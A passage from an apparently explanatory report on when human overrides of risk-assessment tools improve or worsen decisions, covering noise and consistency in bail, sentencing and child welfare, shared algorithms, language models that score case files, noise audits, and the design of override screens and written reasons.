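An average like this combines good overrides with bad ones. It does not follow that a person who is less accurate than a tool has nothing to offer it. Suppose a tool is right about 80 of 100 people and an officer is right about 70, and they disagree about 30. On a yes-or-no question one of them must be right each time, so the tool is right about 20 of the disputed cases and the officer about 10. If the officer overrides in all 30, accuracy falls from 80 to 70. If the officer overrides in only 10 cases and is right in 7 of them, accuracy rises:

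80 + 7 − 3 = 84

What matters is whether the officer is right more than half the time in the cases where they choose to override.

Overrides are most likely to improve accuracy when staff can see a specific fact that the tool lacks or has got wrong, as the Allegheny workers could when they opened a family's real history. The fact also has to bear on the outcome. Bail judges had private information on every report, and those who gave weight to a missing phone number would have done better to ignore it. Contextual information also helped the radiologists, but the bail judges had little time to collect any in five-minute hearings.

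Overrides are also more likely to improve accuracy when the officer can see the tool's errors. Someone who looks can easily spot a zero in place of a family's five earlier reports, but an error of a few percentage points, like most of those in the Dutch software, is hard to notice. People may be especially poor at noticing the worst advice. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, cited by Lee and colleagues, human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

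## Is more consistency always better?

If one officer overrides a tool for a good reason when a colleague with the same facts would have followed it, the agency's decisions become more accurate but less consistent. An agency therefore has to decide how much variation to accept and what kind.

### Why it should not matter who is on duty

The best-known argument for consistency comes from *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. In their 2021 essay based on the book, *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'*, they blame noise for "frequent error and rampant injustice". Harvard Kennedy School's page about the book gives the example of a customer complaint whose outcome depends on who answers the phone. A defendant in Virginia is in the same position if the sentence depends on which judge is sitting.

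Disagreement can also reveal error when nobody knows the correct answer. *Signal failure* (2021), Prospect's review of the book, repeats the book's example of two psychiatrists who separately assessed 426 hospital patients and agreed on the illness only half the time. In each of the other cases, at least one psychiatrist must have been wrong.

Consistency also has practical benefits. The Los Angeles police could not evaluate a programme that each Area ran differently. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, write that discrimination may be easier to detect when every employer uses one algorithm, because the results follow directly from a single ranking.

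Kahneman and his co-authors go further and argue that consistency reduces error even if people converge on a wrong answer. If an insurer's staff all move their quotes for a policy to the average quote, their total squared error falls, even if the average later proves too high. This follows from the noise formula, because the noise disappears and the bias stays the same. But it works only when people can settle on an average, as they can with a price or a number of months.

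### A rule that is wrong every time

A judge must either detain someone or release them. Suppose that 100 people a year in Ruben's county have missed a hearing because they were in hospital, and that all of them would come back to court if released. The score sheet recommends detention if the officer counts the missed hearing and release if the officer excuses it, and judges follow the recommendation.

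| County's practice | People wrongly jailed | Would a second officer score the person the same way? |
|---|---|---|
| Officers decide for themselves, and half excuse the absence | 50 | Half the time |
| Every officer must count the absence | 100 | Always |
| Every officer must excuse a documented hospital stay | 0 | Always |

The second practice is perfectly reliable and jails twice as many people as the first. If jail counts as 1 and release as 0, noise² falls from 0.25 to 0, but bias² rises from 0.25 to 1. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a book review in the Michigan Law Review, raises a similar problem with machine learning. A model that learns from flawed human decisions may repeat the flaws consistently, which removes noise but adds bias.

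One advantage of the uniform mistake is that the county could correct it with a single change to the sheet. But somebody has to notice it first, and the errors in the Dutch probation software affected every office for years before anyone noticed them.

The principle that courts should treat like cases alike does not help the county choose between the second practice and the third. Creel and Hellman (2022) point out in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that if a tool misjudges one person, the principle requires it to misjudge everyone like them. They also draw on the legal scholar Peter Westen's 1982 objection that people are alike only with respect to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman who make widgets equally well are alike to a widget factory but not to a men's basketball team. Similarly, two thieves may be equally likely to reoffend but not equally to blame, so whether they are like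 cases depends on the purpose of the sentence.

### Decisions without a bullseye

Many decisions about people have no single correct answer. *Noise* opens with teams shooting at a target, and Kay (2021), in *Book Review*, describes the book's world as one of "bullseyes waiting to be hit". But Prospect's reviewer notes that the book itself says its error formula does not apply to "evaluative judgments", which have no true value to measure error against. Sentencing, one of the book's main examples, seems to be partly this kind of judgement. The reviewer accepts that variation in sentences may still be unfair, but this is a different complaint from saying that the judges are making errors.

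The book also concedes that errors in opposite directions are rarely equally harmful. Overestimating a lift's capacity may kill people, while underestimating it wastes money. In bail decisions, a missed hearing and a needless month in jail are not equally bad either, so the average of several judges' cut-offs is not necessarily the best one.

Another criticism, made in the Michigan review, is that defining noise as "unwanted" variation skips the question of what is wanted. The review questions why lenient judges should be called noisy when others are about average.

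Psychologists who study how people weigh evidence call the set of weights a person gives to different facts a "policy", and two people with different policies may simply disagree. *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) reviewed the book from this perspective. Kahneman (2022) replied by email that what the book calls pattern noise is part of what these psychologists call policy. He agreed that specialists should make the distinction, but said the book had not been able to cover it for general readers.

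Kahneman also said that the definition is meant for systems in which individuals speak for an organisation and "are expected to speak in a single voice". A probation service fits that description fairly well. Virginia's judges fit it less clearly, because the legislature left each of them free to reject the tool's advice. If two judges would sentence the same person differently because they disagree about the purpose of punishment, neither is necessarily mistaken, but the defendant may get a year more or less depending on which judge is scheduled to hear the case.

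In *Gaurav Sood's review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, Gelman agrees with Sood that the topic is important and that the book's recommendations rest on a selective reading of often weak studies. This gives reason to doubt particular remedies, but does not undermine the measurements of how much judges and assessors differ.

### Does individual attention require different outcomes?

Some arguments for variation are compatible with consistency. If an officer releases Ruben because of a hospital letter that the tool cannot take into account, Ruben's case differs from that of someone who simply didn't turn up. Police Areas with different crime problems also differ, and the Los Angeles Areas often had sensible local reasons for what they did. A consistent agency can treat such cases differently, provided it would do the same for anyone else with such a letter or any other Area with the same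 problem.

The argument that people are owed individual consideration is harder to answer. *Noise* acknowledges that many people found American sentencing guidelines "rigid, dehumanizing, and unfair in their own way", in a passage quoted in Heller's *Impersonal Rules vs Discretion and Kadi Justice*. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the book also discusses other objections, including that people do not want to be treated as cogs in a machine and that some variation helps a society adopt new values.

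But a person can have a proper hearing without the outcome depending on who conducts it. Ten judges could each listen to Ruben's sister and all send him home. He has a reasonable claim to a decision-maker who can act on a relevant fact. A rule that no one may depart from denies him that, however consistently the county applies it. He has a much weaker claim to the chance of drawing a sympathetic judge. Hedden and Raghavan similarly doubt that human review is worth much to a job applicant if it never changes who gets the job, though they allow that some people may value it for its own sake.

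### One tool in five counties

When many agencies adopt the same tool, they share its mistakes. Suppose the police arrest the same 100 people once in each of five counties, and all of them would return to court if released. Each county's tool wrongly recommends detention for 10 of them. The middle column assumes the five tools' errors are unrelated.

| | Five separate tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
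| Wrong recommendations in total | 50 | 50 |
| People with at least one | About 41 | 10 |
| People with five | Almost certainly none | 10 |

The shared tool makes no more errors than the separate ones, but all its errors fall on the same ten people. Creel and Hellman, who write mainly about hiring and lending, think this concentration is the real wrong. In their view, an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces does not wrong the rest, because employers have no duty to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. But if every employer uses the same rule, some people lose access to many opportunities for no good reason. They make an exception for criminal justice, where so much is at stake that a single arbitrary decision can wrong someone.

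Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one. With three candidates and two jobs, each candidate is left without a job in a third of the possible rankings, whether or not the employers share an algorithm. This is a good answer for scarce housing, where giving a place to one household means denying it to another. It is less convincing for bail, because a court can release everyone who deserves it.

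Real tools' errors overlap more than those in the table, so using separate tools offers less protection than the table suggests. Developers often train their models on the same few datasets. Creel and Hellman cite a finding that medical algorithms have relied disproportionately on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York. People also share errors. For example, hiring managers tend to underrate candidates with a non-native accent, according to research that Hedden and Raghavan cite.

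Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, also prove that decisions can get worse overall when everyone switches to the same tool, even if it is more accurate than what any one of them used before, because several independent assessments contain more information than one. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms that made separate assessments hired better people than firms that shared a single assessment of the same accuracy. But firms did best when they all used the average of the separate assessments. So an agency that averages its officers' assessments can benefit from their different views without letting each person's outcome depend on one officer.

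Hedden and Raghavan are more persuaded by another argument for variety, that uniform practice can stop people from learning. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options, each taking whichever had the better record so far. If the better option had an unlucky start, people could abandon it and never learn that it was better. This happened more often when everyone shared records than when they were split into groups.

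Courts face a similar danger because of selective labels. If every county jailed everyone with a score of 5, none of them would learn how such people behave when released. Variation between counties can prevent this, as long as someone records what each county did.

### Equally accurate models, different scores

An agency that wants one tool for everyone still has to choose which one. Equally accurate models can score the same person differently, which is called predictive multiplicity. Suppose two models each classify 80 people out of 100 correctly. They both get the same 12 people wrong, and each gets another 8 wrong whom the other gets right. The agency can't choose between them on accuracy, but they disagree about 16 people, whose treatment will depend on which model it buys. The models also agree about the 12 people they both get wrong, so agreement between models does not prove that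 they are right. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) also makes this point.

Models can differ because their developers used records from different years or because training includes random steps. The Michigan review cites this randomness against *Noise*, which treats mechanical rules as free of noise. A finished model may always give the same answer to the same question, but training it again on the same data could produce a different model. Simple points sheets have a milder form of the problem, since a designer who rounds a weight of 1.5 up to 2 will score some people higher than one who rounds it down to 1.

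This arbitrariness differs from the noise between officers, because two identical people assessed with the same model get the same score. Averaging the predictions of several models reduces the arbitrariness. Banerjee and colleagues also tested sending a case to a human expert when the averaged prediction was unstable or close to the dividing line. This left far fewer wrong predictions unchecked than with a single model, and gave the experts only moderately more cases to review.

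Whether a model's arbitrariness affects people depends on how staff use its scores. Lee and colleagues designed a university admissions experiment to test this. Officers saw scores from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random, and did not know which. Deliberately giving some applicants a worse score would have been unethical, so the researchers relied on existing differences between the models' scores. One model was trained on the 2020–21 admissions cycle and the other on that cycle and the one before. Their scores differed for 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants, by an average of about two deciles, or tenths of the ranking.

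Among the applicants the models disagreed about, the university admitted 4.4 per cent of those whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0 per cent of those whose officers saw the lower one. The difference, 0.42 percentage points with a standard error of 0.33, could easily be due to chance. The data rule out an average effect much above one point, but they don't rule out an effect that applicants would care about. Because so few applicants got in, an effect of one point would have raised an applicant's chance of admission by a quarter.

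Lee and colleagues offer two interpretations. The officers may have taken the score seriously but known not to make much of a small difference, in which case their expertise kept the model's arbitrariness from affecting their decisions. Or they may have given the score little weight at all. Applicants with high scores got in far more often, but this does not show which interpretation is right, because the models were trained to predict the officers' own choices.

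If officers were discounting only small differences, larger gaps should have had more effect. Lee and colleagues found no such trend, which slightly favours the second reading, though only about 1,800 applicants had gaps of four deciles or more. If the second reading is right, the score did not protect applicants from differences between officers either. The experiment did not measure how often two officers would have disagreed about the same applicant.

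The university used the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, with no cut-off. But in a county that recommends detention at 4 points, a model's arbitrary choice between 3 and 5 would change the recommendation, and a judge who usually follows the tool would likely decide the defendant's case differently as a result.

### Two questions about any difference

When two decisions differ, an agency can ask whether the decision-maker could give a reason for the difference, and whether that reason would apply to the next similar case, whoever handles it.

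| Difference | Could someone state the reason? | Would it apply to the next similar case? |
|---|---|---|
| A judge releases Ruben because he missed his hearing while in hospital | Yes | Yes |
| An immigration officer disputes a low risk rating on a Thursday but would have accepted it on a Friday | No | No |
| A Virginia judge gives a 20-year-old a shorter sentence because young people are less to blame | Yes | Usually, since most judges seem to share this view |
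| A judge ignores the risk score because punishment should depend only on blame | Yes | Only before a judge who agrees |
| A family gets transitional housing because a place came free that week | Yes | Only when there is a free place |

The first difference is desirable, unlike the second. The judge who ignores the risk score has an honest reason, but the next defendant may come before a colleague who rejects that reason, so the legislature needs to decide whether it should count. The family's good luck is nobody's fault and may be unavoidable when housing is scarce, but it was unrelated to how much the family needed the place.

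A reason can pass both tests and still be a bad one. A court could state openly that it jails defendants who have no telephone number, and do so in every case, even though a missing number is a poor predictor of misconduct. People can also make up a respectable reason after deciding on other grounds. The second question helps expose this, because a supervisor can check the answer against the files. If an officer excused Ruben's hospital stay but counted the next patient's absence, the hospital stay was probably not the whole reason. If officers would excuse every such absence, the county can add the exception to its score sheet, and officers will no longer need to override the tool for that reason.

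## How can criteria and scoring be made more consistent?

A county's score sheet can excuse hospital stays, but officers will apply the exception inconsistently if one requires a discharge letter and another takes the person's word. Agencies can remove much of this variation before a judge sees any recommendation.

### A rule that two strangers would apply alike

Ruben's scoring sheet adds a point for "No job?", but he works two shifts a week for cash, so it is unclear whether he should get the point. Officers in Virginia disagreed about much the same question. The county could replace "No job?" with a coding rule that states whether work like Ruben's counts as a job.

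| Part of the rule | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the person do at least 40 hours of paid work in the time window? If not, add 1 point. |
| Counts as work | Part-time, temporary and self-employed work, cash jobs, paid sick leave |
| Does not count | Unpaid work, work inside a jail, a job that has not started |
| Time window | The 28 days before the arrest |
| Proof | A payslip, a bank record or a call to the employer. Failing those, accept the person's account and tick "unverified". |
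| No answer | Add no point and tick "unknown". |

If Ruben's shifts last eight hours, he worked 64 hours in the window, and no officer should give him the point. The rule has arbitrary cutoffs, so someone who worked 39 hours gets the point, as does someone laid off five weeks ago after ten years in one job. The county also has to check that answers to the new question predict missed hearings, because it set the points using answers to the old one.

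Some of the clearest evidence that such rules help comes from software. In *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models fill in two blood-clot risk checklists from patients' records. Over three rounds, nineteen specialists agreed on rules for each item, including the phrases doctors typically use in their notes. The researchers revised the rules after trying them on 50 patients, then tested them on 200 patients from 20 other Chinese hospitals. The table shows the average kappa between the chosen model and expert reviewers.

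| Instructions given to the model | Padua checklist | Caprini checklist |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Medical definitions and worked examples | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| The specialists' coding rules | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Definitions and examples barely helped. The improvement came from rules on how to treat what the notes actually contain. People may gain less from such rules than software does, since doctors already know much of what the specialists had to spell out.

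### Taking the answers from records

Minnesota's prisons took risk scoring away from staff. In 2013 caseworkers began scoring prisoners by hand with the MnSTARR, which predicts reoffending after release. In November 2016 the state replaced it with a version that computers score automatically.

Duwe and Rocque (2017), in *Effects of Automating Recidivism Risk Assessment*, compared caseworkers' risk scores with automated scores for people released in 2014. The two sets of scores agreed closely, with intraclass correlations (ICCs) of 0.81 to 0.94, but the automated scores predicted reoffending better. So when caseworkers departed from the automated answers, they made the forecast worse on balance. The ICCs don't measure how closely caseworkers agreed with one another.

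Prediction lost more accuracy where the two sets of scores disagreed more, as the attenuation formula would suggest. Where the ICC was between 0.60 and 0.74, the automated scores correctly ranked about five more of every 100 pairs of men than the hand scores did. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Duwe and Rocque estimated that hand scoring with an ICC in that range would produce more than 1,000 extra errors among the roughly 8,000 people Minnesota releases each year. They proposed calling an ICC below 0.75 poor and reserving "excellent" for 0.95 and above. The PCL-R's ICC of 0.60 in real proceedings is poor by that standard.

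Automation also saves staff time. Duwe and Rocque estimate that each dollar spent returns at least $4.35 in the first year and up to $21.74 after the fifth, though many agencies would first have to upgrade their computer systems. They call the findings "somewhat preliminary", and Duwe worked for the department that developed the tool.

Automated scoring cannot correct errors in the records it uses. If a clerk enters a missed hearing for Ruben when the court had postponed it, a computer will count it every time, whereas an officer who interviewed him might have learned of the mistake. An agency can reduce this risk by showing people the answers recorded about them before it uses the score, and by checking a sample of entries against the original documents.

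Records also contain earlier officials' judgements. Duwe and Rocque suggest asking whether a prisoner had visitors instead of whether the prisoner is a "social isolate", and whether staff have identified the prisoner as an active gang member instead of whether the prisoner has criminal friends. But a prisoner may have no visitors because the family lives 300 miles away, and in Los Angeles nobody had defined what made someone a gang member. According to slides from a talk published by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, recorded outcomes in child welfare also often reflect contact with the system and the discretion of its staff.

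### Language models that read the file

Many of the facts a tool needs are in letters and case notes, which a simple database search can't use. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on the files of 255 patients at a German heart centre. In the most successful version, experts defined every item, the model picked out the relevant facts, and an ordinary formula calculated the score. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, to measure agreement with a panel of cardiologists.

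| Source of the score | Agreement with the cardiologists |
|---|---|
| Treating doctors | 0.31 |
| Model alone | 0.32 |
| Model with excerpts from medical literature, plus a formula | 0.39 |
| Experts' rules, model and formula | 0.78 |

Models working alone often applied the general meaning of a term instead of the score's own definition. One of the scores counts high blood pressure only when the upper reading is above 160, but the models frequently gave the point to patients whose blood pressure was under control. Newer models may do the arithmetic better, but they will still need to be given the agency's definition. The doctors' low figure comes from scores they recorded during routine care, some perhaps copied from earlier visits, so it is weak evidence of how well they would do if they scored carefully.

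*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* also supports dividing the work between a language model and a formula. Eleven models extracted risk factors from invented notes almost perfectly but were only moderately good at assigning the final risk category. Recalculating the result with a formula improved every model's performance.

Models do worse when the patient's file lacks the information needed to score an item. Ma and colleagues' model inferred from notes about raising and dressing a limb that a patient had spent more than three days in bed. Partly because of such guesses, it placed only 22 per cent of the lowest-risk patients (a small group) in the lowest category on the Caprini checklist. Models also do worse on items that require interpretation. Roeschl's models had more trouble with items such as how far heart failure limits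 a patient's daily life, but the cardiologists also disagreed most about those.

Using a model also adds a new source of variation. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), models rated how safely chatbots had handled conversations about suicide. Each model's ratings were consistent over five runs, with agreement of 0.92 to 0.98, but agreement between four different models was only 0.78. Changing supplier, or perhaps just accepting an update, could therefore change people's scores even if their files stay the same. An agency should keep to one version of its model and rerun a set of test files before switching to another.

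High self-agreement can also mean very little. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* reports perfect self-agreement (1.00) for a model that repeatedly rated high-risk helpline conversations, compared with 0.63 for human raters, but the researchers had set the model to minimise random variation in its answers.

An agency also cannot assume that models will rate risks higher than human experts do. Farber's chatbots rated offenders as riskier than the criminologists did, but in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five newer models gave cybersecurity risks an average rating of 1.94, compared with 3.60 from human experts.

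In child welfare, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) found that language tools could help workers spot gaps in a case's progress. But the tools missed developments that take social work training to recognise, and workers most wanted help with those. For now, it may be sensible to have a model compare the officer's completed form with the file and point to the page where they differ, then let the officer decide the answer.

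### Training, certificates and drift

Most tools will still need a person to answer some questions. The usual way to make those answers more consistent is to have all assessors score the same practice files, compare their results with an answer key and discuss the differences. An agency can also certify its assessors, for example by requiring them to score eight out of ten test files within one point of the key and on the correct side of the cut-off before they score real people.

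Retesting is meant to catch drift, a gradual change in how staff interpret a question. It needs an answer key, like the one in Indiana's test, because colleagues who learn from one another can drift together and still agree. The retest should also repeat some of the original files, so that a change in an officer's scores on those files can't be due to harder cases.

There is less evidence for these measures than their popularity suggests, and trials that isolate the effect of certification or retesting are hard to find. The Bureau of Justice Assistance considers some differences between staff inevitable even with extensive training and refresher courses. The three criminologists in Farber's study were all currently certified in the framework they used, but the agreement between them (ICC) was still only 0.56.

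Training raters does not fix a badly worded question. In *Interrater reliability of the violence risk assessment checklist for youth*, 33 physicians and psychologists and 106 staff from other professions rated written cases. On the sixth item, the intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.98 for the first group and 0.72 for the second, so training might help the second group. On the fourth item, the ICC was close to zero for both groups. An agency that gets a result like this should review the item's wording before turning to training, unless its test cases were too similar on that item, which can also lower the ICC.

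The main burden is staff time. If 200 officers each score ten files at 45 minutes a file, the scoring takes 1,500 working hours, plus the time to mark the answers.

### One person scores and another decides

Training doesn't prevent deliberate adjustments. The pretrial officer who would "go back and play with" borderline answers could do so because the officer both entered the answers and saw the recommendation. If the software locks the answers on submission and shows the total only to the judge, the officer can't work backwards from the total. But an experienced officer can add up the points mentally on a sheet as short as Ruben's.

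Many courts already divide the work this way, but it also matters who does the scoring. Virginia lets prosecutors fill in its sentencing form, but Murrie's experiment is a reason not to let either side in a case do this.

A second person is not necessarily an independent check. In research by Gillooly on emergency calls about mental health or public assault, police officers at the scene were about 42 percentage points more likely to code a call as high priority if the dispatch centre had done so (quoted in Council on Criminal Justice, 2024). Part of that gap may reflect how urgent the calls were, but a label can also influence how the next person sees a case. Judges should therefore get the answers behind the score as well as the total. Having different people do the interview and make the decision takes more staff time, and the decision-maker loses what they would have learned from the interview.

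### Rating the parts before the whole

Parole boards and child protection teams also make judgements that no formula covers. People tend to form an overall impression early and interpret later facts to fit it. A social worker who thinks a mother is struggling may see a dirty kitchen as neglect, while a colleague who likes her may assume she had a busy morning.

*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, by Lovallo, Kahneman and Sibony, describes the mediating assessments protocol, a way to delay forming an overall impression. The organisation chooses a few factors in advance. People rate each factor separately, using only the evidence relevant to it, and nobody discusses the overall decision until everyone can see all the ratings. The group then uses its judgement to decide, without giving the ratings fixed weights. One venture capital firm rates company founders by comparing them with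 founders it already knows, because a word like "strong" meant different things to different people. A child protection team could compare families with a few reference cases in the same way.

The supporting evidence comes mainly from job interviews. In 1956 Kahneman replaced Israeli army interviewers' overall ratings of recruits with separate scores for six traits, such as punctuality and sociability. The average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old overall ratings had. An intuitive rating made after the six scores also helped predict performance, and combining it with the average worked best. The protocol adds little work, but its inventors reported only the investment firm's favourable impressions, not measured results.

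A direct test in child welfare found little benefit from splitting a judgement into parts. In *Unwanted variability in child welfare decision-making*, Nordmo, Wilkins and Nordmo (2025) asked 49 Norwegian workers to give ten written cases a single rating for quality of care. Six months later, 44 workers rated specific concerns in the same cases, such as alcohol or violence, and the researchers averaged those ratings. Agreement rose only from 0.50 to 0.54, which could easily be chance. Nordmo and colleagues suspect that the specific concerns were as vague as overall quality of care, since nobody had defined how much drinking should cause concern. Splitting a judgement probably improves agreement only when each part has its own coding rule.

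Structured professional judgement has a longer record in criminal justice. An assessor rates a fixed list of factors and then makes an overall judgement of risk, instead of adding up points. Agreement between assessors varies widely. *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool* reports an ICC of 0.81 for the final judgement on a tool for violent extremism, well above the figure for Farber's criminologists. Agreement also seems to depend on the type of factor. In *Is it possible to use the HCR-20 V2 to assess the risk*, a study of French offenders, the correlation between raters was 0.99 for historical factors, 0.73 for clinical factors and 0.64 for factors about managing future risk.

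If single judgements remain unreliable, an agency can average the scores of two independent assessors. In the earlier example with an ICC of 0.60 (36 ÷ 60), this would halve the variance from scoring, from 24 to 12, and raise the ICC to 0.75 (36 ÷ 48). This doubles the work, so an agency might do it only for scores near the cut-off. Averaging won't help if both assessors misread the question in the same way.

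### Running a noise audit

A noise audit measures how much staff differ, which helps an agency choose among these remedies. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* summarises the procedure from the book *Noise*. An agency could adapt it to a risk tool as follows:

1. Experienced staff prepare about 20 realistic files, from low to high risk, with several near the cut-off, and agree on an answer key. Indiana's three cases per tool were too few for a precise result, while Nordmo's ten gave a range of 0.40 to 0.60 on a scale similar to the ICC.
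2. Managers say in advance how much disagreement they expect and how much they would accept. Executives at an insurance company generally expected differences of about 10 per cent, and the audit found median differences of 55 and 43 per cent on two tasks, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*.
3. The agency picks 30 to 50 assessors at random from all its offices.
4. They all score every file alone, in the same half-day if possible, and then note which facts mattered most. The agency promises not to reveal individual results.
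5. An analyst calculates the absolute-agreement ICC for a single assessor, separates level noise from the rest, and works out how often two assessors would land on different sides of the cut-off.

The last figure is the easiest for managers to understand. If 15 of 20 assessors score a file above the cut-off and 5 score it below, 75 of the 190 possible pairs of assessors disagree (15 × 5), or 39 per cent. The recommendation then depends heavily on which assessor scores the file.

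| Result | First response |
|---|---|
| ICC below 0.75, or more than one pair in ten split by the cut-off | Stop relying on the cut-off until a repeat audit gives a better result |
| One question causes most of the disagreement | Rewrite it or take the answer from a record |
| Some assessors score higher on nearly every file | Show them privately how they compare with colleagues and the key |
| Assessors differ in one direction on some files and the other way on others | Write clearer rules for those kinds of case |
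| Assessors agree with one another but not with the key | Check the key, then retrain |

The 0.75 threshold comes from Duwe and Rocque and is based on one tool in one state. The one in ten is only an illustration. An agency should set its own figures before it sees the results, when nobody yet has a reason to defend them.

Comparing workers with their peers mainly reduces level noise, which made up only about a quarter of the total noise in Nordmo's first survey. Telling workers that they rate lower than 80 per cent of their peers also doesn't show whose ratings are right. *Consistently inconsistent* (Wire, Mitchell and Schiess, 2024) audited two police agencies' responses to mental health calls and found extensive pattern noise among commanders as well as patrol officers. Sending difficult cases to senior staff would therefore not necessarily make decisions more consistent.

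An audit of individual decision-makers can also overstate how much the decisions people receive vary. In Norway, a team reviews the whole file before any major decision about a family, but the workers in Nordmo's study rated short written cases on their own.

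## How should overrides be designed and supervised?

Coding rules and noise audits deal with the form, but the agency must also choose what the decision-maker sees once the software has added up the points, what they must do to disagree, and who checks the decision afterwards. Courts have tried some of these choices on thousands of real people, while others are supported only by laboratory studies or by argument alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that there is still little evidence on when judges' overrides improve decisions and when they make them worse.

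### What appears on the screen

An agency can show a score without recommending an action. Pennsylvania's parole board began receiving machine-learning forecasts in 2013. Richard Berk evaluated their effects and found that the board kept releasing about the same share of prisoners, but he thought the forecasts had changed which prisoners it released and so reduced rearrests. In two probation districts that Jill Viglione and colleagues studied, staff nearly always completed the risk assessment but rarely used the score to decide how closely to supervise someone.

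A recommendation seems to influence judges more than a score alone. Most of Kentucky's judges already used the risk labels, yet they became more lenient when the law attached an action to them. But a recommendation also applies the agency's cut-off to every case, so a badly placed cut-off does more damage than it would if judges saw only the score. A recommendation therefore suits an agency that has settled its policy and checked the cut-off against outcomes.

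The agency also chooses when the score appears. A judge who has just read "30 in 100" will find it hard to form an estimate that ignores it, so some designs ask for the person's own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of slowing people down. Their 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. They accepted wrong advice less often under these designs than when the advice just came with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. A bail judge may react differently, and one who has committed to an answer may stick to it even when the advice is good.

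Even if asking first doesn't change anyone's mind, it gives the agency a record of what each person would have decided alone. If the agency also keeps the score and the final decision, it can count how often advice turned a right answer into a wrong one, at least where the outcome is visible.

People also need to know which facts the score leaves out. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) cites experiments by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong on naive advice weighting, the habit of giving an algorithm's advice about the same weight in every case, whether or not one knows something the algorithm lacks. Suppose a judge puts Ruben's risk at 10 per cent, the tool puts it at 30, and the judge always averages the two. The judge will arrive at 20 per cent with or without the hospital letter, although the letter is a good reason to stay near 10. In the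 experiments, showing people which facts the algorithm had used reduced the habit.

General warnings are less helpful. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, at sentencing if each report came with written cautions. One caution is that the score draws on data about groups. The cautions are the same for every defendant, so they don't help a judge decide which scores to doubt. The judge would know what to check if a note explained that the score counts Ruben's missed hearing but not the reason for it.

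### Choosing which facts to highlight

Guo and Spiess propose an algorithm that reads the whole file and picks out a few facts for the person to consider, instead of giving a score or recommendation. The choice of facts differs from case to case. The person can check each fact, which is harder with a prediction or a written summary.

The difficulty is that a judge can also learn something from the choice of what to show. Suppose a file can contain ten warning signs, each found in one person in five, and the screen shows every sign it finds, up to three. Ruben's screen shows two. A judge who knows the rule will conclude that he has exactly two, because the screen had room for another. If the judge doesn't account for the rule, she will assume that the other eight signs are as common in Ruben's file as in anyone's, and will expect him to have 3.6 signs on average (2 + 8 × 0.2).

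Guo and Spiess distinguish between sophisticated and naive judges. They prove that a selection rule designed for sophisticated judges can perform arbitrarily badly with naive ones, and that the best rule for sophisticated judges can be too hard to compute. They recommend designing for naive judges. An agency can also show the rule on the screen ("all warning signs, up to three") at no cost.

They tested the idea in a simulation with about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, using 44 facts about each home, including the price. Choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the error by more than half compared with showing the same ten every time. The error was also lower than when showing all 43 facts other than the price.

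That last result needs careful interpretation. A reader who weighed all 43 facts correctly would do at least as well, on average, as one who saw only ten, unless the choice of the ten revealed something extra. In the model, the algorithm sees the whole case, apparently including the price, so it can use the price to choose facts and leave out any that would mislead. A risk tool has no such information about whether Ruben will come back to court. The simulation also involved no human readers, so highlighting is a promising design that has not yet been field-tested.

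### Written reasons

Asking for a written reason is probably the most common control on overrides. In 2013 Kentucky's Supreme Court ordered judges to explain in writing why they had set cash bail for someone the tool rated low or moderate risk. Some wrote only "flight risk" or "danger". The tool had already estimated these risks, and the judges gave no grounds for a different estimate, so a reviewer cannot tell whether they had seen something new.

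Virginia asks judges to explain departures from its sentencing guidelines, but ignoring the risk tool does not count as a departure. In the survey of Virginia's judges, six in ten expected that requiring a written reason for refusing an alternative sentence to a low-risk person would increase the use of alternatives. Two-thirds opposed such a rule, many because of the time it would take, which one judge estimated at 3 to 10 minutes a case.

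That burden would be fairly small. In 2016 Virginia's judges refused 1,963 low-risk people an alternative. At 3 to 10 minutes each, the explanations would have taken between 98 and 327 hours across the state, or between 37 minutes and about two hours a year for each of its 161 judges. It is unclear whether they would have changed any sentences. The six in ten were only predicting, and in Kentucky, where judges did have to give reasons, the rise in lenient bail still faded.

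An override form can make empty reasons harder to enter by including fields for one fact, its location in the file, and whether the score already counts it. An entry such as "Discharge letter, page 4, not counted" takes less time to write than a paragraph and is easier to check.

### Supervisors, caps and second readers

Some agencies require a supervisor's approval for an override. Allegheny County has such a rule, which may help explain why its call workers investigated most of the families the software had flagged by mistake, but no study has isolated the rule's effect. At ICE, supervisors became more likely to overrule decisions to release people once the software stopped recommending release. A supervisor usually sees the same recommendation as the officer and knows less about the person, so requiring approval may add a second opinion that also favors the tool's recommendation.

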